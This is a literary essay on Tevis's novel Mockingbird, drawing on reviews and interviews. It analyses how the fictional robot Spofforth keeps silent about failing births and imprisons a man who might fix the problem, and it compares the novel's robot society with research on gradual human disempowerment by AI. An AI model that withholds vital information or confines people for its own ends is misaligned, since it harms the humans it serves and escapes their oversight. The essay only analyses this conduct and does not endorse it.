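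Tevis sets a small example in a hamburger restaurant. Paul is queueing for breakfast behind a man whose orange credit card marks him as important. The man wants fried potatoes, but the robot waitress says he can't have them at breakfast, then that they come only with a certain burger. When he orders the burger, she tells him the burger machine isn't working. He looks ready to scream, but he swallows three sopors and orders toast. Nobody gains from the rule about potatoes, and probably nobody remembers the reason for it. The waitress checks it with the identical robot beside her, who repeats it word for word.

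When Mary Lou breaks the python's case, a far more alarming robot strides in. It is a tall security robot, and it tells her and Paul that they are under arrest and begins to recite their rights. She orders it to stop, be quiet and take the snake away for repair, and it goes. Arrest isn't much of a threat if the prisoner can cancel it, but almost nobody else would think of trying.

Her explanation is that the Detectors may never have detected anyone, because training from childhood made it unnecessary. Simon, the old man who took her in, had never seen a Detector or heard of one catching anybody. Paul's behaviour supports this. He thinks he ought to report her for living at the zoo, as he ought to have reported the burning on Fifth Avenue, but he does neither, and he realises that he no longer hears of people reporting one another. The enforcement he experienced took place years ago, when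 a robot at his dormitory put him in Coventry, an old expression for making everyone shun a person, and he still flinches at the memory.

People also seem to have given up control without much of a struggle. Old Arthur, who swept the school cafeteria, predicted that robots would be running everything within thirty years because humans could no longer do anything for themselves, and he was glad that somebody clever would be around. Spofforth then got his posts by appointment. He planned the distribution of synthetic dairy products in Akron, oversaw the last few thousand private cars, and became a dean because the computer that had run the university broke down. Two human officials still work under him. They forget to record Paul's first calls, and they mention three student suicides as ordinary business. One is visibly pleased to report that the robots have failed at something. As far as Tevis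 shows, nobody pushed these men aside, but they can't do the job.

Tevis's remark describes the novel's present better than its past. Somebody designed the dormitories, which, as the opening chapter makes clear, made the young illiterate as part of their training. Mary Lou recalls her teachers saying that robots were there to "serve" people, in a tone that made the word sound like "control". Simon considered this a special way of lying. Whoever wrote those lessons was doing something to other people, even if the lessons continued long after the writers died. Kat Hooper, reviewing the novel for Fantasy Literature, mentions a factory where robots perpetually make toasters that don't work, and the schools seem to have run in much the same way.

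### What Spofforth could have stopped

Spofforth is hard to fit into a tyranny without a tyrant. The Make Sevens and Eights have synthetic brains with no emotion or self-awareness, but Spofforth has wishes of his own. The strongest is his wish to die, and his silence about the missing births serves that wish.

How far Spofforth's silence counts as an act depends on what he owed people. A fireman who ignores a fire does a greater wrong than a passer-by who ignores it, and Spofforth was once director of Population Control. If he still had that post when the fault began, it was his job to put it right, and his silence was more than a failure to help.

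Spofforth makes a poor conqueror. In *Review of Mockingbird*, Kara.Reviews half expected a mastermind and found him "pretty haphazard". That is a complaint about the plot, but it is also decent evidence about his guilt. He spends his afternoons mending clothing machines for people whose extinction would free him, and he takes good care of the one woman he knows to be pregnant.

Paul's imprisonment is the hardest fact to explain if this society runs on habit alone. While speaking, Tevis said that people could do as they pleased, then corrected himself to "almost", because Paul "gets locked up for what he does". He then made light of it, saying that he had to get an incarceration into every book. Even Fast Eddie, the pool player in *The Hustler*, has to depend on his girlfriend after his thumbs are broken, and Tevis traced that episode to his own long childhood illness.

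The prison may partly reflect Tevis's habits as a storyteller, but within the story it has other inmates, and somebody must have sent them there. Force is rare in this world, but Spofforth uses it on the two people most likely to work out what is happening.

If Spofforth had never existed, the drugs would still have stopped births and, as far as anyone in New York knows, no human could have repaired the computers, so humanity would be ending anyway. If people hadn't withdrawn from one another, others would have raised the alarm, and his silence would have achieved very little. Human withdrawal therefore created the danger and left one robot as the likeliest remedy. Spofforth chose not to act, and he locked up a man who might have found another remedy. He may be most like a nurse who lets a patient die for the sake of an inheritance, in a hospital that all the other staff have left. The nurse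 is guilty, but the other staff's absence also matters a great deal.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need their participation, and that need shrinks as AI systems take over the work. The spread of Tevis's robots through government, medicine, law and manufacturing is similarly piecemeal, until, as Mary Lou remarks, somebody has to switch robots off to find humans paid work. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process, since firms and states that insist on human control may fall behind those that don't. In *Mockingbird* nobody is competing, and the machines are decaying along with the people.

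### Does Tevis preach?

Early reviewers objected less to the idea than to Tevis's heavy-handed treatment of it. Kirkus Reviews thought half the book better than average science fiction but felt that it "hasn't a chance finally against the allegory". The review complained that Tevis's peeves were "jack-hammered mercilessly" and found the meeting in a reptile house, with robot snakes and a plastic fruit, distractingly obvious.

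The scene's allusion to Eden is obvious, and Tevis makes that obviousness part of a sad joke. Paul takes the fruit home and puts it on top of his dictionary. He writes that he wants it to mean something, but it means nothing. He has never heard of Eden, which the reader recognises at once, so all he has is a piece of plastic.

Tevis also believed that parables should be plain. He disliked the obscurity of Nicolas Roeg's film of *The Man Who Fell to Earth*, and he told Wolinsky and colleagues that a parable must be "up front about what's going on in the foreground". He named Jesus and Kafka as good at this, because their audiences know what happens in the story and can then argue, or go to war, over what it means. The novelist James Sallis (2000), in the *Books* column of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, admired Tevis's science fiction for working as fable, satire and adventure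 story at once.

The man who wanted potatoes passes this test easily, but the list of six reasons for the falling population doesn't. Joachim Boaz, who writes Science Fiction Ruminations and gave the novel 4.5 out of 5, thought Tevis weakened his own scenes and images whenever he spelled out why society had declined. He is right about the list, where Tevis tells readers how to interpret the story. Readers could already infer from Paul's memory of machines knocking down his dormitory that no more children were coming.

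Bruce Gillespie was much harsher in *SF Commentary* in 1981, calling the novel "remarkably bad" and criticising the simplicity of its story about a future without literacy. The early journal entries are a fair answer to part of this criticism, because Tevis works out the loss in some detail. Paul owns a dictionary but doesn't see how its words are arranged, so he searches for each one page by page. He also knows so little about the past that he has to deduce there was a time before television because no family in his films owns a set.

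The later parts of the book are harder to defend. Boaz thought the satire in the last third, with its lengthy passages about the evils of contemporary society, was "a bit by-the-numbers". Colin Greenland, who reviewed the novel for *Foundation* in 1980, considered the ending too easy. Tevis said he made it hopeful because he felt hopeful himself, but a species with one known fertile couple would still have poor odds of survival. His working methods may account for some of the unevenness. He wrote very fast, without outlines or research. While writing *Mockingbird* he was tempted to watch some silent films, but decided that this would be a way of avoiding writing.

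Boaz also noticed that in this novel old media enrich people while contemporary media ruin them. Tevis had doubts about his attack on television, and he didn't entirely trust films either. After *The Hustler* was filmed, he could no longer picture his own characters, only Paul Newman and Jackie Gleason, which infuriated him.

The novel itself offers a better distinction, since what a viewer does with a screen probably matters more than the screen's age. Students at Spofforth's school sit alone and drugged in front of abstract patterns on wall-sized screens, with nobody to care about and no story to follow. Paul also watches a screen alone in a room, but he stops his films, puzzles over the captions, reads them aloud and writes down what he felt.

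### Could it happen, and would it happen everywhere?

Hooper enjoyed the novel but found it less believable than other dystopias, because she couldn't easily imagine Americans choosing to be illiterate. The best reply is that most of them didn't choose. Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that, in his experience, Americans weren't reading books in 1949, when he began teaching, and that television made matters worse. People who never read may not protest when schools stop teaching it. But the schools in the novel made children illiterate on purpose. Hooper has found a real gap in the novel's account, because somebody must have decided on that, and the early chapters leave the decision to the shadowy Designers.

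Kara.Reviews called the setting "relatively plausible", since people might well prefer a quiet inner life to the trouble of dealing with one another. It also asked what happened to the developing world, a question most reviewers missed. Technology spreads unevenly, so places without robots or mass-produced pills should have escaped, and free people might still be living there.

According to the talking records box that Spofforth consults in August, more than 17 million people, or nearly nine in ten, live outside North America, and there are dormitories in China. The system had evidently spread a long way, but the scene doesn't explain how it reached billions of people who had never owned a robot. A census kept by machines could also miss people who live without them. Mary Lou and Simon lived in an old desert town, where he hunted and stole cattle from automatic ranches, and no Detector ever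 came. If two people could do that in the United States, a village somewhere else might manage it too. Tevis leaves room for such places but seems to have had little interest in them, since his subject was America.

### Is it a defence of the traditional family?

In the comments under his review, Boaz says he has seen people present the novel as a celebration of traditionalism, including its gender roles, which struck him as odd because of Annabel Baleen. The plot can seem to support that reading, since the state took children away from their parents, people stopped caring for one another, and a man, a woman and a baby offer a new start.

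Annabel belongs to the religious community that Paul stays with on his way back to New York. Its members live together in an old underground shopping mall and share a faith, so they have much of what the city lacks. Yet they take no notice of the work Annabel does for them, and she is the book's best example of lonely work. Company and belief are not enough to make her far better off than the solitary people Paul left behind, because people who live together can overlook someone as thoroughly as strangers who obey the rule of Privacy.

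Spofforth's home is a harsher example of the same thing. He goes out to work, brings home presents for a pregnant woman and talks to her over breakfast. It is the most conventional household in the novel, and he got it by sending her lover to prison. Simon, the best parent in the story, took in a runaway girl who wasn't related to him, and she calls him her father.

Tevis does rely on a couple and their child when he wants to show a future, so the charge has some basis. But he values family life only when the people in it pay attention to one another.

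### Sympathy for Spofforth

Readers who hold Spofforth partly responsible for the end of humanity tend to like him anyway. The writer Jen Fawkes (2025), in *Get Haunted*, attributes this to his being "us-but-not-us". Fawkes thinks readers instinctively recognise themselves in him even though he isn't human.

Tevis had a more practical explanation. He had loved King Kong since he was five or six, and he noticed that monsters and machines carry a great deal of feeling in stories where the humans are "stick figures". He also drew on his own suicide attempts for the opening scene. This makes Spofforth the most vivid character in the book, but it may also make readers too lenient toward him, because they see his suffering in the first few pages and learn much later what he has allowed to happen.

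In *Robot Suicide* (2023), Liz W. Faber examines what that sympathy can hide. She reads Spofforth's death through voluntary euthanasia and eugenics, and questions how much agency he has in dying. She also connects his manufactured Black body, his lack of genitals and his likeness to King Kong with how the novel treats race and disability.

The opening chapter offers her plenty of evidence. Spofforth tests Paul's reading on a film in which a giant ape fails to express its love and falls to its death from a tall building. Spofforth will die in the same way. Comparing black men to apes is an old racist insult, and Tevis's affection for Kong doesn't cancel it. Spofforth's engineers also designed him to be useful and denied him both children and the choice of dying. His death is voluntary in the sense that he wants to die for most of the novel, but other people created the conditions that made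 him want it.

The strongest reply to Faber is that Tevis plainly condemns eugenics in Mary Lou's case. Officials listed her for extinction at birth, yet she is the most capable human in the story. Tevis seems much less troubled by the ending, in which the future belongs to a couple who can have children, while Spofforth, whose makers denied him any, falls from the Empire State Building.
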